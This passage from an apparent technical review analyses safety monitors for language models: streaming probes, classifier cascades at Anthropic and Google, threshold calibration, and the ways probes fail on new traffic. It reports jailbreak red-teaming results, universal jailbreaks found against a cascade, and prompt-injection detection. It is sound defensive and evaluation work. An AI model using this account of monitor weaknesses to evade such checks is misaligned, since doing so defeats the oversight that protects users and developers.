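where $A$ and $B$ are narrow matrices and $s$ is a fixed scale. They add only about 1% to the parameters that the processor has to fetch for each such step. ToRA saves time by fetching $W$ once and using it for both computations. The writing model's output doesn't change.

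The researchers set each threshold on the 1,703 safe responses, then replayed 813 harmful responses with marked onsets:

| | Separate guard model | Hidden-state probe | Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| **5% false-alarm budget** | | | |
| Harmful responses detected | 84.7% | 71.8% | 83.6% |
| First alarm inside the marked harmful passage | 77.1% | 61.5% | 75.6% |
| Median delay after onset | 7 tokens | 7 tokens | 5 tokens |
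| False alarms on other safe responses | 8.6% | 4.8% | 8.3% |
| **1% false-alarm budget** | | | |
| Harmful responses detected | 61.0% | 48.5% | 59.5% |
| First alarm inside the marked harmful passage | 43.3% | 37.0% | 50.2% |
| Median delay after onset | 17 tokens | 12 tokens | 8.3 tokens |
| False alarms on other safe responses | 1.9% | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| **Added time per token** | 85.9% | 1.6% | 3.5% |

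The adapter detects nearly as much as the separate guard with a small fraction of the computation. Under the stricter budget, even the best design misses 39% of harmful responses, and alarms come later. The separate guard's median delay is 17 tokens, so a 17-token buffer would let some harmful text through in about half of the cases the guard detects.

The probe's disadvantage is probably smaller than it appears in the table. On safe responses from BeaverTails, a dataset the researchers did not use to set the thresholds in this test, the probe's false-alarm rate stayed within the 5% limit, while the other two had rates above 8%. The probe's detection rate would have been higher if it had been allowed as many false alarms as the others.

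SingProbe also did best on SingStreamBench, the Sing Team's own test of 210 responses. Its AUROC was 0.986, compared with 0.945 for the separate guard and 0.928 for the adapter. Zibakhsh and colleagues note that the same language model marked the onsets in this test and labelled SingProbe's training data. The main comparison may instead be biased against SingProbe, because its harmful responses come from the makers of Qwen3Guard, and a Qwen3Guard model supplied the onsets for ToRA's training.

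A probe can use only what the writing model represents, and Qwen3-0.6B is a very small model. *SingProbe Technical Report* tested probes on two larger models from Ant Group as they wrote their own responses. Of four detectors, SingProbe had the lowest average F1 on the smaller model, Ling-3.0-tiny (0.47), and the highest on Ling-3.0-flash (0.65). The labels came from a majority vote of the other three detectors, so these scores measure agreement with them rather than accuracy. Still, the change in ranking suggests that a probe may not need an adapter when the writing model is capable enough.

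SingProbe detected harm only slightly better when it used intermediate layers. Its AUROC on streaming responses was 0.977 with the last layer alone and 0.982 with three layers. It added less than 0.5% to the time per token with up to 32 users at once.

The delay from a separate guard also depends on how many users share it and how large it is. The delay is 86% for one user with a guard as large as the writing model, but a service with many users can run one small guard for all of them. On one high-end graphics processor, HaloGuard 2.0 takes 23.7 milliseconds to score the next token of each of 64 responses together. It scores one token while the writing model produces the next, so it adds delay only when it is slower than the writing model. It would fall slightly behind a model that takes 20 milliseconds per token.

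### Checking whole sentences

Some harmful responses have no single token at which the harm begins. *ADTGuard* (2026) gives the example of a response that makes a series of suggestions for ridiculing someone in polite language. The monitor's score rose as the suggestions accumulated and passed 0.5 at token 105 of 236, which was only a formatting mark. By then the user had seen four of the suggestions, but the alarm stopped the other six from being shown.

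A monitor can check at the end of each sentence instead of after every token, so that it has a complete statement to judge. This also reduces the number of checks. In the responses that Yu and colleagues used to measure delay, 160 tokens made up 16 chunks. If every check had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, checking after every token would stop 80% of harmless responses of that length, and checking after every chunk would stop 15%.

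The monitor, SentGuard, is a separate model with 4 billion parameters. The service holds each chunk in a buffer until SentGuard has approved it, so the user sees the text one chunk late. The writing model continues with the next chunk during the check. A check takes 36 milliseconds, and the model takes 200 milliseconds to write ten tokens at 50 tokens a second, so every check except the last finishes while the model is still writing. The checks therefore add 36 milliseconds to the response, compared with 576 if the model paused for each one.

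Across five benchmarks, SentGuard flagged 90.5% of harmful responses within their first two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.4% of safe ones. The false-alarm rate on individual benchmarks ranged from about 4.5% to 15.2%. Training on unfinished responses again helped, raising the share of harmful WildGuardTest responses flagged within two sentences from 61.3% to 88.7%.

The two sentences are counted from the start of the response, as with the streaming content monitor. On WildGuardTest, SentGuard raised its alarm after an average of 4.7% of the response. The point where harm begins isn't marked, so the early alarm could mean that the harm began almost immediately or that SentGuard was reacting to the prompt.

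## Combining a cheap detector with a costly one

The best of the three monitors that Zibakhsh and colleagues compared missed far fewer harmful responses when it could flag 5% of safe ones instead of 1%. Few services could accept blocking 5% of safe responses, but many could check that share more closely. In a cascade, a detector that needs little computation screens every response and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate detector that needs more, before the system decides whether to stop the response. A false alarm from the first detector then uses some extra computation and may cause a short delay, but the user usually still gets the answer.

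### What a cascade costs and what it catches

Let the first detector cost $c_1$ per case and the second $c_2$. If the first passes on a share $e$ of all traffic, called the escalation rate, the average cost per case is

$$c = c_1 + e\,c_2.$$

When harmful cases are rare, almost everything the first stage passes on is harmless, so $e$ is close to its false-alarm rate.

In the simplest cascade, the system stops a response only if both stages flag it. Its detection rate $D$ and false-alarm rate $F$ are then

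$$D = d_1 \times d_2, \qquad F = f_1 \times f_2,$$

where $d_1$ and $f_1$ are the first stage's rates on all cases, and $d_2$ and $f_2$ are the second stage's rates on the cases it receives. Suppose the first stage flags 90% of harmful cases and 10% of harmless ones, and the second flags 90% and 1% of those it receives. The cascade stops 81% of harmful responses and 0.1% of harmless ones. If the second detector costs 100 times as much as the first, the cascade costs about 11% as much as running the second on everything.

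The second stage can't catch a harmful case that the first stage misses, because it receives only the cases that the first stage escalates. If ForeSight were the first stage, at the threshold used in its tests, even a perfect second stage would leave about 40% of harmful responses undetected. The first stage therefore needs a low threshold, which raises the escalation rate.

These losses are also hard to notice because nothing else checks the cases that the first stage lets through. An operator can look for them by sending a random sample of those cases to the second stage. Sampling 1% adds about $0.01\,c_2$ to the average cost, but it reveals only the misses that the second stage can recognise.

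The second check also takes time, but the service has to hold back text only for responses that the first detector flags. At an escalation rate of 5%, that is one response in 20.

### Anthropic's first cascade

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives the most detailed account of a cascade in commercial use. It describes four successive systems for blocking jailbreaks that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The oldest has one classifier for prompts and another for responses. The next has a single "exchange classifier", which reads the response together with the prompt because some responses look harmless on their own. It was harder to get past but needed 50% more compute.

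The third system is a cascade of two exchange classifiers. The first is about a third of the size and cost of the second, and passes on about 10% of traffic. Setting $c_2$ to 1, the formula gives

$$c = \tfrac{1}{3} + 0.10 \times 1 = 0.433.$$

The first stage contributes 0.333 to this total, or 77% of it, the share Cunningham and colleagues report. Halving the escalation rate would therefore save only 12% of the compute. To save much more, Anthropic needed a first stage that used less compute.

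This cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier, but part of that saving came from the newer model in the second stage, which already used three times less compute on its own. The cascade itself therefore accounts for a factor of about 1.8, somewhat less than the 2.3 calculated from the rounded figures in the formula.

### A probe on every layer

In the fourth system, a linear probe on the writing model's hidden states replaces the small classifier. The probe joins the hidden states from all layers into one vector and takes a weighted sum. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state, this takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. The compute for the first stage is then close to zero, and the compute for the cascade is roughly $e\,c_2$.

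If $z_t$ is the probe's raw score at token $t$, training smooths out isolated spikes by using the average over the last 16 tokens:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k}.$$

Windows of about 16 tokens worked better than much shorter or longer ones. In use, the system instead mixes each new score into a running average, so it has to store only one number.

The training labels cover whole exchanges and do not mark where the harm begins. If every token had equal weight, training would push the probe's score towards 50% on an opening shared by a harmful and a harmless exchange. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by weighting each token's loss in proportion to $e^{\bar z_t}$, which gives high-scoring tokens a larger share of the total. SingProbe uses a similar method.

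Take three positions with averaged scores of −4, −4 and 3. The last one gets 99.8% of the weight. The loss depends on the label as follows:

| | Equal weights | Weights that favour high scores |
|---|---|---|
| The response is harmful | 2.70 | 0.06 |
| The response is harmless | 1.03 | 3.04 |

The weighting barely penalizes the probe for calling the opening of a harmful response harmless, but it triples the penalty for the one false alarm in a harmless response. In Anthropic's tests, the averaging and the weighting each improved the probe, and using both worked best.

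The tests used about 7,000 exchanges from red-teaming, in which people try to break a system's safeguards. Each detector's threshold allowed it to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real conversations. The all-layer probe missed about 1.4% of attacks. It did better than the small classifier from the earlier cascade and almost as well as the larger one.

Probes on fewer layers consistently did worse. This is evidence against stopping at an early layer, even for a separate detector that would do so to save computation.

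The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifiers did. If it refused requests by itself, scientists would bear much of the cost. In the cascade, most of these requests should need only a second check, but the probe still influences the final decision:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

If the probe's score is 3 (a probability of 95%) and the classifier's is −4 (2%), the combined score is −0.15, which corresponds to a probability of 46%. The classifier's score can outweigh the probe's when they disagree, but only if it is further from zero.

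### Results in production

In December 2025, Anthropic ran the fourth system on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a shadow deployment, which records verdicts without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic for a second check, and the system would have refused 0.05% of all traffic.

The reported savings agree with the compute formula. The earlier cascade used 0.433 of the compute needed to run its second stage on everything, and the new one should use about 0.055. That is a 7.9-fold reduction, and Cunningham and colleagues report about 8-fold. The reduction is about 40-fold compared with the single exchange classifier.

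| System | Computation (oldest = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities found | Red-teaming attempts | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The paper contrasts the 0.05% refusal rate of the system with a probe with the 0.38% that Anthropic had published for an earlier system in 2025. In the table, however, the single exchange classifier and the cascade of two classifiers both refused fewer requests than the system with a probe. These rates come from separate deployments, so differences in traffic may explain the gap. Still, they provide no evidence that adding the probe reduced refusals, and its clear advantage is that it needs less computation.

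The evidence that the last system is more robust is also weak. Red-teamers spent about 1,700 hours on it and found one serious vulnerability, defined as an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. If the system were exactly as vulnerable as the cascade of two classifiers, the expected number of serious vulnerabilities in that many attempts would be 1.7, and red-teamers would find one or none 48% of the time by chance. Even at the oldest system's rate, they would find one or none about 12% of the time. These calculations treat attempts as independent and the older rates as exact.

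Nobody in that exercise found an attack that made the model answer all eight questions in such detail. Nobody found one against the cascade of two classifiers in its bounty programme either, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it using automated tools and substantial effort.

### Why different errors help

The second stage's published error rates can't be applied directly to a cascade, because its errors may overlap with those of the first stage. Suppose the first detector flags 10% of harmless cases and passes them to the second, which would flag 1% of all harmless cases if used alone. If their errors are unrelated, the second flags 1% of the cases it receives, and the cascade's false-alarm rate is 0.1%. If the first flags every harmless case that the second would flag, the rate stays at 1%, and the first stage saves computation but prevents no false alarms.

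But when the system stops a response only if both stages flag it, unrelated errors also lower the detection rate. If each stage catches 90% of harmful cases, the cascade catches 81% when their misses are unrelated and 90% when they miss the same cases. Averaging the two scores eases this trade-off, because a high score from one detector can outweigh a low score from the other.

If both scores have random errors with variance $\sigma^2$ and correlation $\rho$, the variance of their average is

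$$\frac{\sigma^2(1+\rho)}{2}.$$

Suppose scores are normally distributed and harmful cases score two standard deviations higher than harmless ones on average. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, one detector catches 37% of harmful cases. Averaging the scores of two such detectors catches 49% if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, and 69% if their errors are uncorrelated. If they make identical errors, the second adds nothing, however much compute it uses. A cascade gets most of this benefit only if the first detector passes most of the harmful cases to the second.

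Anthropic's tests support this explanation. On jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores correlated less with the larger classifier's scores than the smaller classifier's did. Combining the probe with the larger classifier stopped more attacks than using either alone or combining the two classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for each pair using the test data, which slightly favours the combinations, but equal weights did almost as well.

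On this test data, a cascade of the probe and the larger classifier stopped more attacks than the classifier alone and used a hundredth of the computation. The saving was smaller in production, where an escalation rate of 5.5% implies that the cascade used about an eighteenth of the classifier's computation.

### Sending on the uncertain cases

A first stage can escalate the cases it scores as most suspicious, as Anthropic's does, or those it classifies with the least confidence. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) took the second approach. It used probes on layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B to detect "high-stakes" conversations, in which a model's output could have serious consequences. This category is broader than harmful requests, since it can include requests for medical advice.

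At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best probe detected 43% of high-stakes cases and the best language-model monitor detected 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither is good enough to use alone when false alarms affect users directly. They suggest using probes as a first filter at false-alarm rates of 20% to 40%, where probes detect far more high-stakes cases. Such a filter would still send at least a fifth of harmless traffic to the second stage.

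Their cascade ranks all cases by the probe's score, sends a chosen share from the middle of the ranking to a language model, and averages the two scores for those cases. It matched a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B monitor while running that monitor on only 40% of cases. Pairing the probe with a weaker 1-billion-parameter monitor also gave better results than the probe alone. This is good evidence that the two made different errors, because a weaker copy of the same detector would not have helped. No cascade beat the best monitor, a prompted Llama-3.3-70B, though some came close with much less compute.

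Choosing cases from the middle of the ranking worked in these tests because half of the cases were high-stakes, which put the boundary between the two groups near the middle. In ordinary traffic with one harmful case in 100, the middle of the ranking would be almost all routine, harmless requests. The second stage would check these while the suspicious cases near the top went unchecked. An operator should therefore select cases using fixed score limits instead of positions in the ranking.

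Some of the probe's mistakes came from single words. It classified a question about carrying a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but not after the researchers removed the word "emergency". A language model that reads the whole sentence could correct an error like this, but only if it is given the case to review.

### Google's probes for Gemini

Google uses two fixed limits. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. The probes use only a middle layer's activations on the prompt, so they can flag a request before the response begins.

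Long prompts were the main difficulty. A probe that averaged its scores over all tokens missed 99.1% of attacks placed in long prompts, some of which ran to about a million tokens. If ten harmful tokens score 5 and the other 99,990 tokens in a prompt score −1, the average is −0.9994, almost the same as with no harmful tokens. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, still missed 87.9%. A cascade that used either probe as its first stage, at the same threshold, would miss most of these attacks because the first stage would not pass them to the second.

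The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected calculates a weighted average within every window of ten tokens and takes the highest:

$$s = \max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}\alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}\alpha_j},$$

where $v_j$ is the score for token $j$ and $\alpha_j$ its learned weight. In the example above, the harmful passage would give a score of 5 however long the prompt was. This probe missed 3.0% of attacks in long prompts.

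Taking a maximum over so many windows brings back the problem of repeated testing. One probe that took the maximum over single tokens flagged 82.1% of harmless long prompts, while the selected probe flagged 1.2%. Training on long prompts also solved the problem but required 22 times the resources.

The selected probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Kramár and colleagues prompted to act as a classifier, had different strengths:

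| | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmless prompts flagged** | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary long prompts | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Short questions about cybersecurity | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Conversations about cybersecurity | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| **Attacks missed** | | |
| Short prompts | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long prompts | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Conversations over several turns | 26.3% | 13.5% |
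| Known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| New jailbreaks written by a model | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The paper summarises these results in a single weighted error, 2.64% for the probe and 2.04% for Flash. According to the text, the weights are 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on cybersecurity questions. But the published totals match a weight of 2 for missed attacks. With the stated weights, the errors would be about 4.2% and 3.1%, which would put the probe further behind Flash.

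In the cascade, the system treats a prompt as harmless if the probe's score is below a lower limit and as an attack if it is above an upper one. It asks the language model only about the scores in between. The detection rate is therefore

$$D = P(\text{above}\mid\text{harmful}) + P(\text{between}\mid\text{harmful}) \times d_2,$$

where $d_2$ is the language model's detection rate on the prompts it receives. If 30% of attacks score above the upper limit, 60% fall between the limits, and the model catches 90% of those, the cascade catches 84%. This saves second checks on the clearest attacks, but the second stage can no longer correct a false alarm above the upper limit.

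To choose the limits, Kramár and colleagues start by sending every prompt to the language model, then gradually switch prompts to the probe from both ends of the ranking. Each switch saves one call to the model but may add an error. At each step, they extend whichever end adds the least error per call saved. A system can also alternate at random between two pairs of limits to get an average number of model calls between theirs.

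A cascade that sent 8% of prompts to Flash had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. The paper also reports beating Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost, but by the cost formula, sending 8% of prompts would cost about a twelfth as much as using Flash alone. The larger saving probably comes from sending only about 2%, unless the prompts sent to Flash were unusually short. Many of the error bars overlap, so the ranking of the methods is uncertain. Sending more prompts to Flash eventually made the results worse, presumably because Flash overruled the probe on cases the probe had judged correctly.

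### Adding terms only when the score is uncertain

The later stages of a cascade do not have to be separate language models. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, built one from a single polynomial classifier. It starts with an ordinary linear probe and adds more complex terms:

$$s = w_0 + w\cdot h + \sum_{k=2}^{5}\sum_{r=1}^{64}\lambda_{k,r}\,(u_{k,r}\cdot h)^k.$$

Here $h$ is the average hidden state over the prompt, and the other letters are trained parameters. The higher powers let the classifier respond to combinations of features, so a pair can count as a warning even if neither feature does alone. For example, squaring $a+b$ produces the term $2ab$, which is large only when both $a$ and $b$ are large.

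After adding the terms of each power, the system converts the score so far into a probability and stops if the result is clear enough. Suppose it stops below 10% or above 90%. A linear score of −4 gives 2%, so it stops. A linear score of 0.4 gives 60%, so it adds the squared terms. If these raise the score to 1.3, the probability is 79%, so it adds the cubic terms. If those raise the score to 2.5, the probability is 92%, so it stops and flags the prompt.

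This only works if each shortened version is a good classifier on its own, so Oldfield and colleagues train the terms one power at a time and leave the earlier ones unchanged. When they trained the whole polynomial at once, the shortened versions were unreliable.

On harmful prompts from WildGuard's dataset, the full polynomial scored 0.04 to 1.35 F1 points higher than a linear probe across four models. For Gemma-3-27B, F1 rose from 88.0 to 88.9. Stopping early gave almost the same results as evaluating every term, and on average it used only slightly more parameters than the linear probe.

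The saving is small compared with the language model's own computation. With 64 products for each of the four higher powers, the full polynomial takes roughly 257 times as much computation as a linear probe. For a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, that is about 2 million operations, once per prompt, while a 27-billion-parameter model uses about 54 billion for every token. An operator could therefore run the full polynomial on every prompt.

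Its stages also share the same averaged hidden state, so none of them can recover information lost in the averaging. Oldfield and colleagues suggest adding a separate model as a final stage, which can recover that information because it reads the original text.

### Cascades in current systems

In September 2026, Anthropic still used a probe followed by a classifier to prevent misuse in cybersecurity, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The probe screens all traffic and passes anything it flags as related to cybersecurity to a separate language model trained as a classifier. The verdicts of the probe and the classifier together determine whether to block the conversation.

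The first stage here detects a topic rather than harm. Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar arrangement at OpenAI, where a fast classifier first checks whether content relates to biology. Recognising a topic is easier than judging whether a request is dangerous, so a topic filter may miss fewer harmful cases. But it also escalates legitimate work on the topic, which makes the second stage more expensive to run for a service with many programmers or biologists as users.

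Even after a final alarm, the system can pass the request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. When the classifiers block a request to Fable 5.1, most interfaces pass it to Claude Opus 4.8, which has weaker cyber abilities. For the earlier Fable 5, Anthropic said it would notify users when this happened. With this fallback, a user affected by a false alarm gets a less capable answer instead of no answer, so the operator can accept more false alarms.

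In its explanation of Fable 5's cyber classifiers, Anthropic describes a "safety margin" of harmless and low-risk requests that it blocks on purpose so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for previous models. The margin includes some debugging and log analysis requests, which Anthropic would prefer to allow. According to the system card, Fable 5.1 blocks fewer harmless requests than Fable 5 did at launch, but its safeguards still trigger more often than those of Claude Opus 5.

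Google has also deployed probes for cyber misuse in the public versions of Gemini, drawing on work by Kramár and colleagues. Kramár and colleagues warn that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. During red-teaming, Cunningham and colleagues found that faulty infrastructure could allow a jailbreak even when the classifiers worked. They recommend testing the system from end to end. In a cascade, this includes checking that escalated cases reach the second stage.

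## Setting the alarm threshold and measuring false alarms

Every detector needs a threshold, whether it works alone or in a cascade. To choose one, an operator has to estimate how many false alarms it will cause in real traffic, where harmful responses are much rarer than in most test sets.

### What happens when harmful responses are rare

Suppose a service handles a million exchanges, of which 100 contain a harmful response. The adapter that Zibakhsh and colleagues built detects 83.6% of harmful responses with a 5% false-alarm budget and 59.5% with a 1% budget. If those rates held for this service, the results would be:

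| | 5% false alarms | 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms | 84 | 60 |
| False alarms | 49,995 | 9,999 |
| False alarms per correct alarm | about 600 | about 170 |

In general,

$$\frac{\text{correct alarms}}{\text{false alarms}} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\frac{D}{F},$$

where $\pi$ is the share of exchanges that are harmful, $D$ is the detection rate and $F$ is the false-alarm rate. In this example the first factor is 1 in 9,999, and no improvement in the detector changes it. For half of the alarms to be correct at a detection rate of 59.5%, the detector could flag only about one harmless response in 17,000. Even Anthropic's cascade, which would have refused 0.05% of traffic, would stop 500 of these million exchanges, five times the number that are harmful.

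### Why F1 and AUROC hide the problem

F1 depends on how common harmful cases are in the test set. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the adapter's rates give an F1 of 88.7 at the looser threshold and 74.1 at the stricter one. In the million exchanges of real traffic, the order would reverse, with an F1 of 0.3 at the looser threshold and 1.2 at the stricter one.

Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, measured this effect with an email classifier that caught 99.6% of unwanted emails and flagged 0.8% of legitimate ones. The share of its alarms that were correct fell from 99% when about half of the emails were unwanted to 71% when 2% were unwanted.

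AUROC doesn't depend on how common harmful cases are, but it gives little weight to the low false-alarm rates that operators need. Suppose 50 of 1,000 harmless cases score above every harmful case and the other 950 score below every harmful case. The AUROC is 0.95, but any threshold that detects a harmful case also flags at least 5% of the harmless ones.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested a probe that predicts whether an AI agent will carry out instructions planted in a tool's output. The probe's AUROC over single attempts was 0.92, but with the threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the planted instructions at least once in ten attempts.

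Gao also found that a detector can improve as an alarm while its AUROC gets worse. Training a refusal predictor for low false-alarm rates lowered its AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918. But at a threshold meant for 10% false alarms, detection rose from 78% to 81% and false alarms fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. The result was exploratory, and a version trained for a 5% limit did worse than the original.

### A rule for setting the threshold

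To set a threshold, an operator runs the finished detector on $n$ harmless cases that played no part in its training and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. For a permitted false-alarm rate $a$, the threshold is the score at position

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-a) \rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. The detector raises an alarm only when a new score is above the threshold.

With 19 cases and a limit of 10%, $k$ is 18, so the threshold is the second-highest score. The score of a new harmless case from the same source is equally likely to land in any of the 20 positions among the sorted scores. It triggers an alarm only if it lands in one of the top two, which has a 10% chance. This method is called conformal prediction, and conformal risk control extends it to other kinds of error. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) uses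 the same rule to decide when a robot should switch to a safer controller.

With too few cases, $k$ is larger than $n$ and no such score exists. For example, with 500 cases and a limit of 0.1%, $k$ is 501, so the rule permits no alarms. That limit requires at least 999 cases, and with exactly 999 the threshold is the highest score.

As with conformal risk control, the limit holds only on average over calibration samples. With 999 cases, there is a 37% chance that the true false-alarm rate is above 0.1%, and a 5% chance that it is above 0.3%. Gao uses a stricter version that keeps the true rate within the limit with 95% probability. It requires enough cases to make $(1-a)^n$ at most 0.05:

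| Permitted false-alarm rate | Harmless cases needed for the average guarantee | Harmless cases needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

These are minimum sizes, and a detector calibrated on so few cases may miss many harmful ones. For one detector of high-stakes prompts, Gao had 69 harmless calibration cases. With that few cases and a 5% limit, the stricter rule allows only the highest score as a threshold. On new prompts, the detector flagged 0.7% of the harmless cases and 64% of the high-stakes ones at this threshold, although its AUROC was 0.957. A larger sample would probably have allowed a lower threshold and more detections.

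Small calibration samples also make the false-alarm rate less predictable. Bista and colleagues drew repeated calibration samples for their email classifier, with a false-alarm limit of 1%. The rate averaged 0.6% whatever the sample size, but its standard deviation was 0.6 percentage points with 100 emails and 0.2 with 1,000. They recommend using at least 1,000 emails.

### Tied scores and repeated scores

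The rule can greatly reduce detection when many cases have the same score. This often happens when the detector is a language model that states a probability, as the second stage of a cascade might. In tests by Bista and colleagues, GPT-4o gave only ten different scores to tens of thousands of emails. An operator could choose a threshold with 1.5% false alarms or one with 0.1%, but nothing in between. A limit of 1% therefore required the 0.1% threshold, which lowered detection from 89% to 56%. In a separate test with random sampling, averaging three runs per email instead of using one gave more distinct scores and raised detection from 29% to 73% at the same false-alarm rate.

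Claude Sonnet 4's scores took 11 distinct values. A threshold chosen on validation emails for a 1% false-alarm rate flagged 4.0% of legitimate test emails, while the conformal rule flagged 0.8%. Chance alone can hardly explain such a large error, given 1,705 legitimate validation emails. More likely, the threshold fell on a score shared by many emails and the program flagged all of them. If so, the conformal rule's advantage in this test came mostly from how it handles ties.

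For a streaming monitor, the false-alarm limit applies to whole responses if the operator applies the rule to the highest score from each harmless response. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) does this for robots, using the highest score from each successful attempt at a task.

*TrajGuard* (2026), a streaming monitor for jailbreaks, sets its threshold at the 99.5th percentile of harmless streaming scores, aiming for at most 0.5% false alarms. If these are scores at individual tokens, a harmless response of 500 tokens would average 2.5 scores above the threshold. TrajGuard reacts only to three high scores in a row, and its alarm only starts a second check, but it could still flag far more than 0.5% of harmless responses.

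### Checking a published false-alarm rate

A report of no false alarms means little without the number of harmless cases tested. If the true rate were 5%, a test of 60 cases would still produce no alarms about 5% of the time. When a test produces no alarms, the upper limit on the true rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases. Zero alarms in 60 cases can't rule out a rate just under 5%, and zero in 3,000 can't rule out one just under 0.1%. Five alarms in 1,000 cases give a measured rate of 0.5%, but the true rate could be about 1%.

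Zero alarms can also mean that the detector never had a usable threshold. Another of Gao's tests had only 23 harmless calibration cases, too few to set a threshold for even a 10% limit under the stricter rule. The detector raised no alarms, and Gao reports this as an abstention rather than a false-alarm rate of zero.

### When the traffic changes

Like the guarantees for early exit, the threshold rule can fail when new cases come from a different source. The adapter's 5% threshold flagged 8.3% of safe responses from a separate dataset, which would mean about 83,000 false alarms in the million exchanges. In Gao's tests with planted instructions, two thresholds meant to give a 10% false-alarm rate gave rates of 18.7% and 20.0% on new tasks. Gao calculates that chance alone would produce a rate of 18.7% or more only about 0.2% of the time.

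Small changes in traffic matter most when the false-alarm limit is strict. Suppose a detector flags 0.1% of harmless traffic, which is the limit, and then 1% of that traffic shifts to a new kind of request that it always flags. The false-alarm rate rises to about 1.1%, eleven times the limit. Updating the language model has a similar effect on a probe because it changes the hidden states. Bista and colleagues recommend collecting new harmless cases and resetting the threshold after every update.

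A threshold set on one kind of harmless prompt can also fail on another. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested detectors on 15 chat models. Some of the harmless prompts, such as a request for synonyms for "murder" in an essay, contained alarming words. With the threshold set on these prompts, a well-trained probe caught far more harmful requests than the models refused. But at the same threshold, it flagged 59% of harmless requests in jailbreak format, while the models refused 4% of them.

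### What probes learn from their training data

New data can also make a detector miss harmful cases. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on the hidden states of seven chat models at the end of each prompt. The paper reports accuracy above 98% on held-out prompts from the training collections, but drops in accuracy of 15 to 99 percentage points on other collections.

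Each new collection contains only harmful or only harmless prompts, so its accuracy figures translate directly into detection or false-alarm rates:

| New collection | Type of prompt | Result across models |
|---|---|---|
| Dolly | Harmless | 5% to 21% wrongly flagged |
| HarmBench | Harmful | 0% to 31% detected |
| AdvBench | Harmful | 0.4% to 43% detected |

The largest losses therefore came from missed harmful prompts. On Dolly, some losses were as small as 4 points. A badly placed threshold could cause many misses even if the probe still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones, but the paper reports no AUROCs that would show whether it did. The training data may also have contributed. The harmful training examples were mostly questions, while the harmless ones came from Alpaca, a collection of instructions. A probe could partly learn to separate questions from instructions, and would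 then miss the harmful instructions in AdvBench.

Wang and colleagues ran several tests to find out whether the probes relied on such surface cues:

- A simple classifier that only counts words and short phrases was usually more than 95% accurate on the familiar data, so a high score there doesn't require hidden states.
- GPT-4o replaced the harmful content of prompts but kept their structure, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless versions.
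- When GPT-4o then reworded the harmless versions, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them correctly.
- On XSTest, a set of safe questions with alarming words, the probes flagged 40% to 80%.

This is strong evidence that these probes relied on vocabulary and sentence structure. It doesn't mean the models couldn't recognise harm. When the researchers asked three of the models directly whether prompts were safe, they answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time on every collection.

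A probe can rarely flag safe questions that contain alarming words and still flag many other harmless requests. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) trained probes for five models and set each threshold to catch about 95% of harmful requests. The probes rarely flagged the safe XSTest questions. Schwarz then tested them on 70 pairs of requests, each with a harmful and a harmless request on the same topic. They caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests but also flagged 69% to 99% of the harmless ones. AUROC fell from above 0.99 to between 0.70 and 0.86, so raising the threshold would mainly have replaced false alarms with misses. Training on such pairs restored the probes' ability to tell harmful from harmless requests in the three models on which Schwarz tried it.

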